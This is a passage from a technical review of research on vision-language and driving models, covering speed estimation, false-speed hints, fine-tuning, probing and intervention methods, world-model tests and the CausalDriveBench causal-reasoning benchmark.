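Two baselines are more informative than chance here. A model that always followed the hint would score 0% on current speed, because the hint is always from the wrong class. A model that ignored the hint would keep its score from the video alone. With five frames, the median of those scores across the six models is about 30% on current speed and 47% on future speed. The 11% is therefore closer to the result of always following the hint than to the result of ignoring it. Adding frames did not make the models less likely to follow the hint, with one partial exception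 on future speed.

The prompt presents the speed as a fact, and the answer format has no option for reporting a conflict, so a model that accepts the number is in one sense following its instructions. The test does not show what the models would do if asked to compare the number with the video. But the results on the video alone suggest that they can barely tell the car's speed from the frames, so they would have little to check the number against.

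### Fine-tuning on speed

Winter and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL and Alpamayo-1.5 separately on each question, using 20,275 samples from 560 other nuScenes scenes. They trained small sets of added weights and kept the original weights frozen. The table gives macro-F1 with five frames and three classes.

| Model and question | Answer before | Answer after | Probe before | Probe after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
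| Qwen3-VL, marked vehicle | 30.5% | 71.0% | 41.1% | 69.9% |
| Qwen3-VL, ego now | 40.9% | 90.1% | 77.3% | 89.0% |
| Qwen3-VL, ego in 3 s | 51.4% | 72.4% | 61.8% | 71.0% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, marked vehicle | 29.7% | 52.9% | 60.7% | 63.6% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, ego now | 44.3% | 79.4% | 74.4% | 83.0% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, ego in 3 s | 32.9% | 50.6% | 69.0% | 77.0% |

After training, Qwen3-VL's answers matched the accuracy of its probes on all three questions. Training only the language model raised accuracy on current ego speed to 89.0% for Qwen3-VL and 82.4% for Alpamayo-1.5. This supports the view that both models had the information and needed to learn to report it. Alpamayo-1.5 still had a large gap between its answers and its probes on future speed. The researchers did not tune the settings for either model and trained the two with different batch sizes, so Alpamayo-1.5's smaller gains do not show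 that it is harder to train.

The researchers also trained Qwen3-VL to answer in km/h, which cut its error on current ego speed from 10.4 to 2.9 km/h, about the same as the probe's. For the marked vehicle, the error fell from 15.5 to 8.8 km/h, close to the probe's 8.1. This is lower than the 11.7 km/h error of a constant guess, but still as large as the error that distorted the time to collision in the earlier example.

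In training, the model learned the answer format as well as the speed. A version of Qwen3-VL trained on the three classes had an error of 15.5 km/h when asked for the current speed as a number, which was higher than before training. Training on numbers carried over much better to classes, where the model scored 88.7%. But this model still used only 44 different whole numbers for current speed, and 82% of its non-zero answers were even, whereas a probe on the same activations gave a smooth range of speeds.

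On future speed, Qwen3-VL's gain of 21 points did not depend on the order of the frames. The trained model scored 72.4% with ordered frames and 72.2% with shuffled ones. On current speed, shuffling lowered its score by about three points, so training had made it slightly more sensitive to order on the question where order matters less. The most likely explanation is that training on future speed mainly taught the model to recover the current speed and assume that it would continue. Untrained Qwen3-VL scored nearly as well on future speed, 69.4%, when the prompt included the true current speed. The trained model's error of 6.7 km/h is also consistent with this explanation, since it was well above the 4.1 km/h error from assuming that the true current speed would not change.

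### The objection that cars measure their own speed

A car doesn't need a language model to estimate its speed, because wheel sensors measure it far more accurately than any model in these tests. Developers could reasonably supply the measured speed and leave the model to interpret the scene. Winter and colleagues' results support this, since giving the models the correct speed improved nearly all their answers about future speed.

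However, the measured speed has to be right, and the false-hint test suggests that a general VLM would not detect an error. Wheel sensors can give the wrong speed when the wheels lock or spin on ice. Developers could have a conventional program outside the model compare the measured speed with the video, using visual odometry like the baseline of Schäfer and colleagues. The vehicle would then depend on someone having built this check.

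Planners that receive the vehicle's speed can also rely on it too much. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) found that planners tested on nuScenes relied mainly on the vehicle's own state and made little use of the camera images. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) reports that the trajectory error of one such planner, VAD, rose by more than 800% when the researchers set its speed input to zero. These planners are not language models, but Alpamayo-1.5 shows the same dependence. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that removing the record of the vehicle's recent motion changed the planned forward movement roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras.

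The odometer also doesn't measure other vehicles' speeds. Some vehicles carry sensors that do. The nuScenes cars had five radars for measuring the speed of objects, according to the survey *Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2021). If a vehicle lacks such sensors, or its VLM receives only camera images, other vehicles' speeds have to be estimated from the video, and the general models encoded those speeds worst. Supplying the ego speed may make that estimate more dangerous, because the models tended to attribute the ego speed to the other vehicle. In the collision example, a model that made this mistake would calculate that the gap to the lead car was not closing.

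## Does a model drive by what a probe finds in it?

Winter and colleagues could read the ego vehicle's speed from the activations of every VLM they probed, but a successful probe does not show that the network uses what the probe finds. Activations carry forward much of the input, and training puts little pressure on a network to remove harmless information.

The score can also be misleading. The probe may have detected something that correlates with speed, such as the width of the road, or it may have learned the task from its own training examples, relying little on what the model encodes.

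### Control tasks

The standard check on how much a probe has learned by itself comes from research on text. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed giving the probe a second, meaningless task. Suppose a probe labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. In the control task, each distinct word gets a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears. The random labels have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe should be able to learn them only by memorizing words. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

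selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If a probe scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones, its selectivity is only 5 points. Such a probe can memorize random labels, so its 95% score is weak evidence about the model. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy, which supports using linear probes in the driving studies.

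Selectivity can mislead. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best solution to a control task is memorization, whereas in real language a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 94.3% on the real task and 74.5% on the control task. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. One possible reason is that activations usually record which word is present, which is what a probe needs for the control task.

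Memorization is a smaller worry in driving studies that test the probe on new scenes, as Winter and colleagues did, because speeds memorized from one street are useless on another. Features that correlate with speed, such as road width, are a bigger worry, and control tasks do not rule them out. The random labels in a control task are unrelated to road width or the car's motion, so a probe that relied on width alone would still look selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that the model encodes the target. That inference is safe only if nothing else in the scene correlates with the target. Counterfactual pairs, such as those of Theodoridis and colleagues, address this problem directly.

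### Changing the activations

To test for use, researchers edit the activations and watch the output. If w is the direction that a probe has found in the activations h, they can push h along it (steering) or remove the part of h that lies along it (erasure):

steering: h′ = h + a · w / |w|

erasure: h′ = h − (w · h / |w|²) w

Here *a* sets the size of the push. After erasure, the probe gives the same reading for every input. Researchers can also run the model on two inputs and copy some activations from one run into the other, which is called patching.

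If steering a VLA towards "faster" makes it brake, the cause might be the speed information, but any large enough push could disturb the network. Researchers therefore repeat the edit with random directions of the same length. They need many, because some have much larger effects than others. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compares its results with shuffled labels and random directions, and finds that the two controls differ more in their spread than in their averages. It therefore measures each result against the spread of its control.

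If steering does not change the output, the model may not use the speed information, or the output may not depend on the place where the researchers made the edit. A positive control, an edit that should change the output and is made at the same place, can distinguish these cases. If the positive control also fails, the test is inconclusive.

### Policies that predict other cars

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim et al., 2026) applied probes and interventions to three driving models. The models take as input a list of numbers describing the road and the vehicles on it, not camera images, and none of them is a language model. The results can therefore show how a network that drives uses its predictions about other vehicles, but not what a VLM perceives.

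The first model is a policy with 1.4 million parameters that learned by imitating recorded human drivers. The second is a policy with 1.2 million parameters that learned by self-play, in which copies of the policy drive among each other and receive rewards. The third, SMART, predicts the trajectories of several vehicles together. All three used scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, but for the first two the researchers left out scenes with traffic lights or overpasses.

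The researchers divided the 100 by 100 m area around the ego vehicle into 64 squares, each 12.5 m wide, and trained linear probes to predict which square a vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. For the imitation policy, the macro-F1 was above 50% for the ego vehicle and below 10% for other vehicles. Random guessing would score at most 1.6%, so the network contains some information about where other vehicles will go, but not much that a linear probe can read.

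Some of that information is already easy to read from the input. The next table therefore shows, for the self-play policy, the probe's gain over the same kind of probe on the raw input, in points of macro-F1.

| Training scenes | Reached goal | Hit another vehicle | Gain, 1 s ahead | Gain, 4 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49.1% | 9.1% | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 1,000 | 87.5% | 6.0% | 7.3 | 6.8 |
| 5,000 | 86.1% | 4.0% | 6.4 | 5.1 |
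| 10,000 | 98.9% | 2.3% | 5.6 | −0.8 |

The policy trained on 10,000 scenes drove best, but a linear probe on its activations forecast four seconds ahead no better than a probe on the raw input. Vehicles in self-play also become easier to predict, so part of the decline in the activations' advantage may come from a stronger raw-input probe. Still, the policy could evidently cause fewer collisions without a better linear forecast at that range.

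The next table compares an early and a late layer of the imitation policy. Positive numbers mean the early layer was easier to read.

| Training scenes | Other vehicles, 1 s | Other vehicles, 4 s | Ego vehicle, 1 s | Ego vehicle, 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.1 | 0.0 | +0.6 | +3.1 |
| 1,000 | +0.9 | +0.4 | +0.5 | +4.2 |
| 10,000 | +1.6 | +1.6 | −1.1 | +2.1 |
| 80,000 | +0.5 | +0.2 | −1.9 | +1.4 |

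Jeon and colleagues conclude that later layers discard information about other vehicles and focus on the ego vehicle's plan. With enough training data, the results for one second ahead fit this conclusion, but the ego vehicle's position four seconds ahead was still easier to read from the early layer. For other vehicles, the differences between layers are small, and the early layer's advantage peaks at 10,000 scenes and then shrinks, although the researchers describe it as widening with more data. Even if the late layer does lose information about other vehicles, that would not prove that the network ignores them, since it may already have taken them into account in the plan. The self-play policy has no late layer to probe in this way.

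To link prediction errors to driving errors, the researchers looked at the seconds before collisions. In the imitation policy, the probe's signal for the area next to the ego vehicle was weak four, three and two seconds before impact and became strong only in the last second, when a car at 54 km/h could no longer stop in time. The self-play policy showed a similar pattern in far fewer collisions. This suggests that the policies crashed because they registered the other vehicle too late. But the researchers compared these moments with average driving, and a comparison with equally dangerous encounters that ended safely would be more convincing.

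They then added the probe's direction for a chosen square to another vehicle's activations in an early layer, so that the network would predict that vehicle there. Some of these interventions put the vehicle in the ego vehicle's path, and others corrected a wrong prediction. They used a second probe, on a later layer, to read the ego vehicle's plan. The plan changed as intended in 36 of 59 cases for imitation, 37 of 58 for self-play and 40 of 64 for SMART. The imitation policy changed its route in 20 of the 23 cases that called for it, but sped up in only 4 of the 15 that called for more speed.

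These results are evidence that predictions about other vehicles influence the plan. However, the outcome is a probe's reading of the plan, not the vehicle's action, so the intervention could have changed the reading without changing the driving. The researchers also show random edits in only a few examples. The plan stayed the same in some of these and began to zigzag in one. Without a success rate for random edits, it is hard to know how much of the 61% to 64% is due to the predictions themselves.

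### Motion that the robot did not command

In *Knocked Off Course*, Zlotnikov, Alali and Ben-Shahar (2026) ran a more tightly controlled test on three VLAs: Uni-NaVid (7 billion parameters), LightNav-0 (4 billion) and OmTrackVLA (0.6 billion). The models steer a robot that follows a person through simulated buildings, and they share the basic design of VLAs that drive cars.

The researchers pushed or turned the robot after its commanded step, as a slope or a bump might. The camera moved with it, so a model could in principle work out from the images that the robot had not moved as commanded. At the highest severity, the models lost 81% to 95% of their normal success rate when a sudden turn took the person out of view.

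Uni-NaVid and OmTrackVLA lose some of the information early, because they represent the current frame with an 8 by 8 grid of tokens but compress each earlier frame to 2 by 2. Zlotnikov and colleagues measured the effect by using probes to estimate the camera's rotation from pairs of frames, including real driving footage from the KITTI dataset. They scored the probes by R², which is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for always guessing the average. With both frames at 8 by 8, Uni-NaVid's features gave an R² of 0.94. Compressing only the earlier frame lowered it to 0.30, and after the projector it was 0.05. For OmTrackVLA, the corresponding figures were 0.86, 0.20 and 0.19.

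When the researchers replaced the earlier frame with an unrelated one from the same drive, R² at full resolution fell to 0.03 and 0.15. The probes therefore read the motion mainly from the change between frames, not from the type of street. However, these probes were given the similarities between patches of the two frames, and computing those similarities is already part of measuring motion. Simpler probes on the same features recovered less information about motion in two of the three models. The features contain the evidence for motion, but the models may not have computed the motion from it.

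Large turns were still detectable after the compression. The researchers looked for the direction of these turns in the "decision state", the activation from which the model computes its action. They trained linear probes on undisturbed driving and tested them on turns the robot had not commanded. At the most informative layer, the probe was right 74% of the time for Uni-NaVid and 94% for LightNav-0 in one set of buildings. For OmTrackVLA it was right 34% of the time, which is also informative, because reversing every answer would give 66%. With shuffled training labels, the probes scored between 50% and 51%.

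Information about the correct direction would have helped the models find the person again after a sudden loss. They did so within 20 steps in 37% to 52% of cases. A simple program that turned the robot back in the correct direction succeeded in 89% to 97%, and one that chose the direction by a coin flip succeeded in 53% to 60%. The models' first turns were in the correct direction only 57% to 64% of the time.

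To test whether the models used the direction at all, the researchers made counterfactual pairs. They rendered each episode again with the turn reversed and every earlier frame identical, then copied activations from the reversed run into the original. For example, if the robot steers 4° left in the original and 4° right in the reversed version, the difference is 8°. If copying part of the activations moves the steering 2° towards the reversed version, that part accounts for 25% of the effect. The table gives these shares for the same buildings.

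| | Uni-NaVid | LightNav-0 | OmTrackVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy at the most informative layer | 74% | 94% | 34% (reversed) |
| Share carried there by the whole decision state | 24% | 2% | 1% |
| Share carried there by the probe's direction | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Share carried at the last layer by the whole decision state | 100% | 73% | 100% |
| Share carried at the last layer by the probe's direction | −1.0% | 0.2% | 1.7% |

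The probe's direction carried almost none of the effect, even at the last layer, where the whole decision state carried most or all of it. At the most informative layer, 20 random directions did about as well as the probe's. Probe results alone can be misleading. In LightNav-0, replacing the entire decision state at the layer where the probe was right 94% of the time hardly changed the steering, because most of the effect came through other tokens.

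The steering mainly followed the person's position in the image. Strips of the image containing the person accounted for at least 2.5 times as much of the effect as other strips of the same width. Steering by image position works while the person is in view, but it fails when the robot's own motion is the only clue to where the person went.

Zlotnikov and colleagues also tried steering and erasure. As a positive control, they pushed the activations along the direction for the person's position. This had no measurable effect in three of the nine combinations of model and building set, so the tests on those three were inconclusive. In the other six, steering along the direction for the turn never increased the corrective turn, and erasing that direction changed the share of corrective turns by at most one percentage point.

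The tests covered one linear direction, so the models might still use a non-linear or more distributed representation of the turn. After fine-tuning, Uni-NaVid's steering began to correct for turns with the person out of view, yet the probe's direction still carried less than 1% of the effect. The model had evidently learned to use its motion in a way the probe did not identify. A negative result of this kind therefore shows only that the model does not steer by the direction the probe found, not that it makes no use of its own motion.

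### Testing for a coherent map

Even a quantity that the model uses may not belong to a consistent picture of the world. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested for this consistency in transformers trained on turn-by-turn routes through Manhattan, based on taxi data. The model had to predict the next turn from the start, the destination and the turns so far. The true state is the current intersection and the destination.

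By the usual tests, the models did very well. Nearly all their predicted turns were legal, and a linear probe could identify the current intersection about nine times in ten or better. The researchers then added two requirements:

1. If two routes lead to the same intersection with the same destination, the model should allow the same continuations after both.
2. If two routes lead to different intersections, the model should allow some continuation after one that it rules out after the other.

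Models trained on efficient routes often failed both. The researchers reconstructed the street map that the predictions implied and found streets that do not exist, some of which would have to pass over others. The errors mattered little on ordinary trips, but forcing a detour at about one turn in a hundred cut the share of valid routes from nearly all to roughly two thirds.

The first requirement would apply well to driving. Two clips may begin differently but end with the vehicles in the same positions, with the same speeds and accelerations. A model with a coherent state should then predict the same effects of braking in both cases, but a speed probe can be accurate even if the model does not.

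*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) proposes an inductive-bias probe, which tests how a model learns new tasks. The researchers fine-tune the model on small sets of examples that depend only on the supposed state, then see how it generalizes. If the model organizes its knowledge around that state, it should treat inputs with the same state alike. In one experiment, a transformer learned to predict the orbits of planets accurately, but when the researchers fine-tuned it to predict the forces on the planets, its predictions did not follow Newton's law of gravity. The formulas that best matched those predictions made no physical sense and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

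A probe result alone therefore supports a modest claim, for example that ego speed is linearly readable from a model's last layer on nuScenes footage. To claim that the model has a world model, meaning a state and a transition rule, researchers would also have to show that its driving depends on that speed and that it makes the same predictions whenever the state is the same. Neither of the 2026 studies does this for a language model that drives a car.

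### Is a partial model enough?

One reply is that this standard is too high, because a driver needs to model only the parts of the world that matter for the task. Engineers use simplified models of a car's motion, and a vehicle can follow traffic safely without predicting every other vehicle correctly. Jeon and colleagues found cases where the ego vehicle's plan stayed close to the correct one despite wrong predictions about neighbouring vehicles. The taxi models also gave valid directions for nearly all ordinary trips.

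This reply is reasonable for conditions like those in training. But good performance there does not show whether a model has learned a useful simplification or a set of habits that works only on familiar roads. Vafa, Chen and colleagues found that models trained on random wandering recovered a much more coherent map and coped better with detours than those trained on efficient routes, presumably because they had seen streets that an efficient driver avoids.

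Jeon and colleagues found a comparable weakness in driving when they removed the other vehicles from 10,000 test scenes. The policies left the road more often and made less progress towards their goals, even though an empty road should be easier to drive. They had apparently come to depend on other traffic, which is nearly always present in the recorded scenes. The drop in performance was smaller for policies trained on more scenes.

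## Does it understand what causes what on the road?

A policy that drives worse on an empty road has learned that other traffic is usually present, which is different from learning how that traffic affects the ego vehicle. Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy sorts questions about the world into three levels, and association is only the first.

### One junction, three kinds of question

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the levels with an example at a junction. The ego vehicle is driving through on a green light, a pedestrian is standing by the crossing, and a car is parked at the side of the road.

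- **Association:** how likely is the ego vehicle to proceed when the light is green? In symbols, P(proceeds | green).
- **Intervention:** how likely is it to proceed if something turns the light red? In symbols, P(proceeds | do(red)).
- **Counterfactual:** the light was green and the vehicle proceeded. Would it still have proceeded if the light had been red?

The "do" means that something sets the light to red, regardless of what would normally determine its colour. At the junction, as with braking and danger, two things can be associated without one causing the other. Cars in the next lane usually set off on the same green light as the ego vehicle, so their movement is good evidence that it can go. But if a driver in that lane jumps a red light, the ego vehicle still has to wait, and a model that had learned only the association might follow.

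A counterfactual also depends on what actually happened. Suppose the pedestrian had stepped out when the ego vehicle was 15 m from the crossing. Braking at 5 m/s², the vehicle would have stopped in time from 36 km/h, which takes 10 m, but not from 54 km/h, which takes 22.5 m. Working out whether it would have stopped therefore requires its actual speed and position as well as the general rule that cars brake for pedestrians.

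Driving researchers often use "counterfactual" more loosely. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, point out that earlier researchers mostly asked how the vehicle's action should change in the current scene, which is a question about an intervention. Chembu and colleagues check for this by deleting the vehicle's observed behaviour from each question. If the question still has an answer, they classify it as an intervention.

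### Active, dormant and distractor

At the junction, the green light is why the vehicle is proceeding, the pedestrian could soon matter, and the parked car doesn't matter. CausalDriveBench calls these *active*, *dormant* and *distractor*. The test for an active object X imagines the last two seconds without it and asks whether the vehicle's present state S, meaning its speed, acceleration and change of heading, would be different:

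active(X) ⇔ S(scene) ≠ S(scene without X)

dormant(X) ⇔ X is not active, but a change that X could make within 0.5 s would make it active

distractor(X) ⇔ X is neither active nor dormant

A light that the vehicle has just passed can still be active, because without it the vehicle would not have entered the junction.

The first formula handles a queue at a red light poorly. Removing either the light or the stationary car ahead would still leave the other holding the vehicle back, so neither would count as active. The annotation rules avoid this by keeping both as active when each alone would be enough to hold the vehicle back. That is sensible, but the labels then depend on these rules as well as on the definition.

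Some of those rules are debatable on safety grounds. To count as dormant, a road user must show some sign of moving towards the ego vehicle's path, so a parked car whose door might open is a distractor, as is a pedestrian standing near the crossing but facing away. A program also relabels road users behind the ego vehicle as distractors, which it did in 1,483 cases, although a car following closely matters when deciding how hard to brake. A model with the habits of a defensive driver could lose points for taking these road users into account.

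Two annotators independently labelled 50 samples. They agreed well on which objects were active (0.87, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect) and which were distractors (0.91). They agreed less on which were dormant (0.63), a label that requires judging what someone is about to do.

### From recorded scenes to questions

Chembu and colleagues took 3,189 moments from nuScenes and had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 draft a graph of causes and effects for each, using camera images, a map and the measured motion of other road users. Human reviewers checked every graph and edited 46% of them. Each graph contains several objects, so the share of wrong labels was well below 46%. The reviewers changed a label from cause to distractor 1,739 times and from distractor to cause only 314 times, so the model mostly erred by labeling objects as causes when they weren't. Chembu and colleagues take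 this as evidence that leading models do not yet identify causes reliably, though they say their prompts may be partly responsible.

A language model then wrote 7,285 questions from the graphs of 815 varied moments. Yes/no questions make up 83.3% of them and four-option questions the rest, which gives a chance level of

0.833 × 50% + 0.167 × 25% = 45.8%

An annotator who could not see the official answers gave the same answer on 362 of 365 sampled questions. The final answers seem much more reliable than the first drafts of the graphs, although an annotator who follows the same rules would also agree with debatable answers. The result is also a rough human score of 99%, but the annotator had the map and the measurements, which the models did not receive.

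### Thirteen models

The researchers tested ten VLAs trained for driving and three general VLMs, most with about 8 billion parameters. Each model received images from four cameras at four moments, the ego vehicle's recent path, and a navigation command.

| Model | Type | All questions | Active | Dormant | Distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason2 | general | 70.6% | 68.7% | 70.2% | 72.0% |
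| ImpromptuVLA | driving | 69.3% | 69.1% | 63.9% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | general | 66.0% | 56.7% | 64.1% | 73.5% |
| OpenREAD | driving | 63.8% | 69.8% | 60.6% | 60.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | general | 62.9% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 64.3% |
| Orion | driving | 57.3% | 30.3% | 53.3% | 78.1% |
| UniDrive-VLA | driving | 54.9% | 65.9% | 53.8% | 47.5% |
| RecogDrive | driving | 54.3% | 69.9% | 48.6% | 45.9% |
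| SafeAuto | driving | 49.4% | 56.6% | 41.8% | 47.6% |
| WiseAD | driving | 39.4% | 50.6% | 32.1% | 34.5% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | driving | 36.9% | 46.4% | 30.7% | 32.7% |
| SimLingo | driving | 34.0% | 44.7% | 34.2% | 26.2% |
| OmniDrive | driving | 24.1% | 30.9% | 20.6% | 20.9% |

The best model scores 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The driving models average 48.3%, barely above chance, and the general models average 66.5%. All the models struggle with yes/no questions about whether the vehicle would have behaved the same if an active object had been different. They average 54.3% on these questions, and the best scores 67.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

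Two language models also graded the explanations. For all 13 models, the explanations scored lowest on describing the conditions under which an object would matter, averaging 0.54 out of 2.

Four models scored below chance. Ignorance of causes can't explain OmniDrive's 24.1%, since guessing would score higher. The answer format may explain some of the low scores, because the researchers marked an answer wrong whenever their program could not read it. Orion scored 0% on most kinds of multiple-choice question and 68.7% on the yes/no questions, and Chembu and colleagues attributed the zeros to unreadable output. Winter and colleagues also had trouble getting Alpamayo-1.5 to follow an answer format in their speed tests. Some driving models may have lost the ability to follow instructions about how to answer, which would lower their scores regardless of what they know about traffic.

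A fixed preference for "yes" or "no" could also explain part of the pattern. Some questions include a false claim that a distractor caused the vehicle's behaviour, which the model should reject. SimLingo, UniDrive-VLA, WiseAD and Alpamayo-1.5 scored 14% to 17% on these. The same four scored 58% to 72% on questions about two independent causes, in which learning about one cause makes the other less necessary as an explanation. Orion had the reverse pattern, with 94% on the first kind and 12% on the second. Chembu and colleagues suggest that weak models do well on the second kind because they favour "no". A preference for "yes" would fit the four models' scores better, because a model that favoured "no" should also have rejected the false claims about distractors.

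The three models with the best overall scores got only 27% to 34% of the two-cause questions right. This is much worse than guessing, so the wording of these questions or their official answers are worth rechecking.

Eight of the ten driving models did better on active objects than on distractors, by 9 to 24 points, while the general models on average did worse. The researchers conclude that training on driving makes models treat conspicuous but irrelevant objects as causes. This may be right, but a tendency to answer "yes" would produce the same gap.

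### Driving models and their parents

To estimate how much ability a model loses when it is trained on driving, Chembu and colleagues compared four driving models with the general models they list as the parents.

| General model | Score | Driving model | Score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.0% | OpenREAD | 63.8% | −2.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.0% | UniDrive-VLA | 54.9% | −11.2 |
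| InternVL3.5-8B | 62.9% | RecogDrive | 54.3% | −8.7 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 70.6% | Alpamayo-1.5 | 36.9% | −33.7 |

Only the first two comparisons clearly match a model with its actual parent. RecogDrive's parent is InternVL3-8B, an earlier version of the model in the table. The comparison of Alpamayo-1.5 with Cosmos-Reason2, which shows the largest loss in the table, may also use a relative of the parent. Chembu and colleagues name Alpamayo-1.5's parent only as "Cosmos-Reason" and cite a paper on an earlier Alpamayo. They describe Cosmos-Reason2 as a further-trained Qwen2.5-VL, but the report they cite for it is about Cosmos-Reason1.

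The researchers also compared the two models' activations in the last ten layers. Across different questions, Cosmos-Reason2's activations varied in the equivalent of 43 to 58 independent directions. Alpamayo-1.5's varied in only 1.4 to 3.7, except on counterfactual questions. The layers that produce its answers therefore represented different questions almost identically, so the model would tend to repeat itself even if earlier layers had computed something useful. OpenREAD showed no such collapse. Alpamayo-1.5's collapse suggests that it lost much of its general ability to answer questions, so its score is weak evidence about its causal knowledge.

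In the middle layers, the activations of Alpamayo-1.5 differed greatly from those of Cosmos-Reason2. Chembu and colleagues attribute this to heavy retraining, but the activations would also differ if Alpamayo-1.5 was not actually built from Cosmos-Reason2. They explain the differing losses by what each model's developers rewarded in training. They base this explanation on three models and did not test it by retraining any.

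### From the answer to the trajectory

For 1,000 of the questions (209 about interventions and 791 about counterfactuals), the right answer implies that the vehicle should behave differently from how it did in the recording. The models had to answer these questions and also predict the vehicle's trajectory in the changed scene.

In one counterfactual item, the ego vehicle is driving straight at 5.86 m/s (21 km/h) towards a parked truck on the other side of the road. The model must determine whether the vehicle could have kept going without steering if the truck had drifted half a lane towards the centre line, then give the vehicle's position after 0.5, 1 and 1.5 seconds. If nothing changes, the vehicle is 2.9, 5.9 and 8.8 m further on.

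If the reference trajectory moves 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 m to the right at those times without slowing, a model that ignores the truck and drives straight on has an ADE of 0.5 m. The 13 models averaged 3.09 m on the counterfactual items, so a model could have a much lower error than that average on this item without reacting to the truck.

Ignoring a reason to brake produces a larger error. In an intervention item, the vehicle is turning left at 4 m/s when a pedestrian steps onto the crossing ahead. If the reference brakes at 2 m/s², the vehicle stops after two seconds and 4 m. A vehicle that keeps its speed covers 12 m in the item's three seconds, and its ADE is about 3.6 m.

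No recording can show what a human driver would have done in a scene that never happened, so the reference trajectories are synthetic. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed each trajectory's positions one by one, while programs checked for collisions, lane position and physical limits. A final check removed 177 of the 1,177 candidates. Each question has only one reference trajectory, but slowing down and moving over may both be safe, so a trajectory with a high error isn't necessarily dangerous.

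The next table gives the ADE in metres for the recorded and changed scenes. For the changed scenes, the last two columns give the share of trajectories that stayed essentially the same and the share that changed meaningfully in the right direction.

| Model | Recorded scene | Intervention | Counterfactual | Same as before | Changed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniDrive-VLA | 0.68 | 2.90 | 1.96 | 42.0% | 20.1% |
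| RecogDrive | 1.19 | 4.30 | 1.97 | 89.0% | 3.9% |
| ImpromptuVLA | 1.27 | 5.69 | 2.97 | 23.0% | 15.0% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 1.31 | 2.70 | 1.70 | 34.0% | 16.8% |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 1.79 | 3.46 | 4.91 | – | – |
| WiseAD | 2.91 | 1.97 | 1.57 | 17.5% | 48.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.68 | 5.76 | 3.58 | 24.5% | 14.9% |
| OpenREAD | 3.97 | 4.34 | 4.61 | 42.9% | 10.2% |
| SimLingo | 4.65 | 5.07 | 2.12 | 80.4% | 3.4% |
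| OmniDrive | 5.39 | 4.51 | 2.48 | 46.7% | 10.7% |
| SafeAuto | 5.43 | 4.53 | 3.35 | – | – |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 7.71 | 4.81 | 4.18 | 22.2% | 16.0% |
| Orion | 8.10 | 7.88 | 4.73 | 98.7% | 0.0% |

Chembu and colleagues describe three ways models fail. One is that some models are frozen, giving the same trajectory whatever the question supposes. Orion, RecogDrive and SimLingo left at least 80% of their trajectories unchanged. The evidence for this failure is good because it comes from comparing a model's own outputs and doesn't depend on the synthetic references.

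The researchers infer that other models swerve too far from the ratio of their error on interventions to their error on the recorded scene, which is 4.5 for ImpromptuVLA. But the ratio is also high for a model that predicts the recorded scene well and then ignores the intervention, because its prediction stays the same while the correct trajectory changes. RecogDrive, with a ratio of 3.6, is classed as swerving too far even though it left 89% of its trajectories unchanged.

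The third failure is to fall back on a short, generic trajectory, such as slowing to a stop. The evidence is that six models had errors on the counterfactual items that were roughly 0.5 to 0.6 times their errors on the recorded scenes. But the recorded scenes cover three seconds and the counterfactual items two at most, and position errors grow with time. A constant speed error of 1 m/s gives an ADE of 1.75 m over the longer period and 1 to 1.25 m over the shorter one, so a model with no tendency to stop could still have a ratio of 0.57 to 0.71. The intervention items last three seconds, and OmniDrive, SafeAuto, InternVL3.5 and Orion had lower errors on those as well. The first three may therefore be falling back on short trajectories. Orion almost never changed its trajectory, so it can't have been stopping in response to the question.

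WiseAD is the exception. It changed nearly half of its trajectories correctly, more than twice the share of any other model with a comparable figure, but scored below chance on the questions.

Across the 13 models, the correlation between question accuracy and trajectory error on the recorded scenes was −0.1. If models with better answers also drove better, the correlation would be strongly negative, so Chembu and colleagues conclude that the two abilities are unrelated. With only 13 models, however, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.5, so a fairly strong link is still possible. Models with a dedicated trajectory decoder also generally did better than those that write coordinates as text, which could hide a link between understanding and driving. Checking whether correct answers go with correct trajectories within a single model would be more informative.

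The researchers also ran a small test of whether stated reasoning affects the trajectory. In one scene, the ego vehicle accelerates through a green light. They replaced the reasoning of four models with five texts that called for caution, emergency braking, acceleration, a left turn or a right turn. With camera images available, the text made almost no difference to any model's trajectory.

It can be sensible to ignore a text that contradicts the cameras, so the results without images are more informative. Without images, OpenREAD's trajectories began to follow the texts, and they did so more clearly when the researchers also removed data on the vehicle's recent motion. Alpamayo-1.5's trajectories did not respond to the texts even with both removed, while Qwen3-VL and Cosmos-Reason2 produced meaningless trajectories. A single scene can show that a trajectory is sometimes independent of the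 reasoning, but measuring how often requires larger tests.

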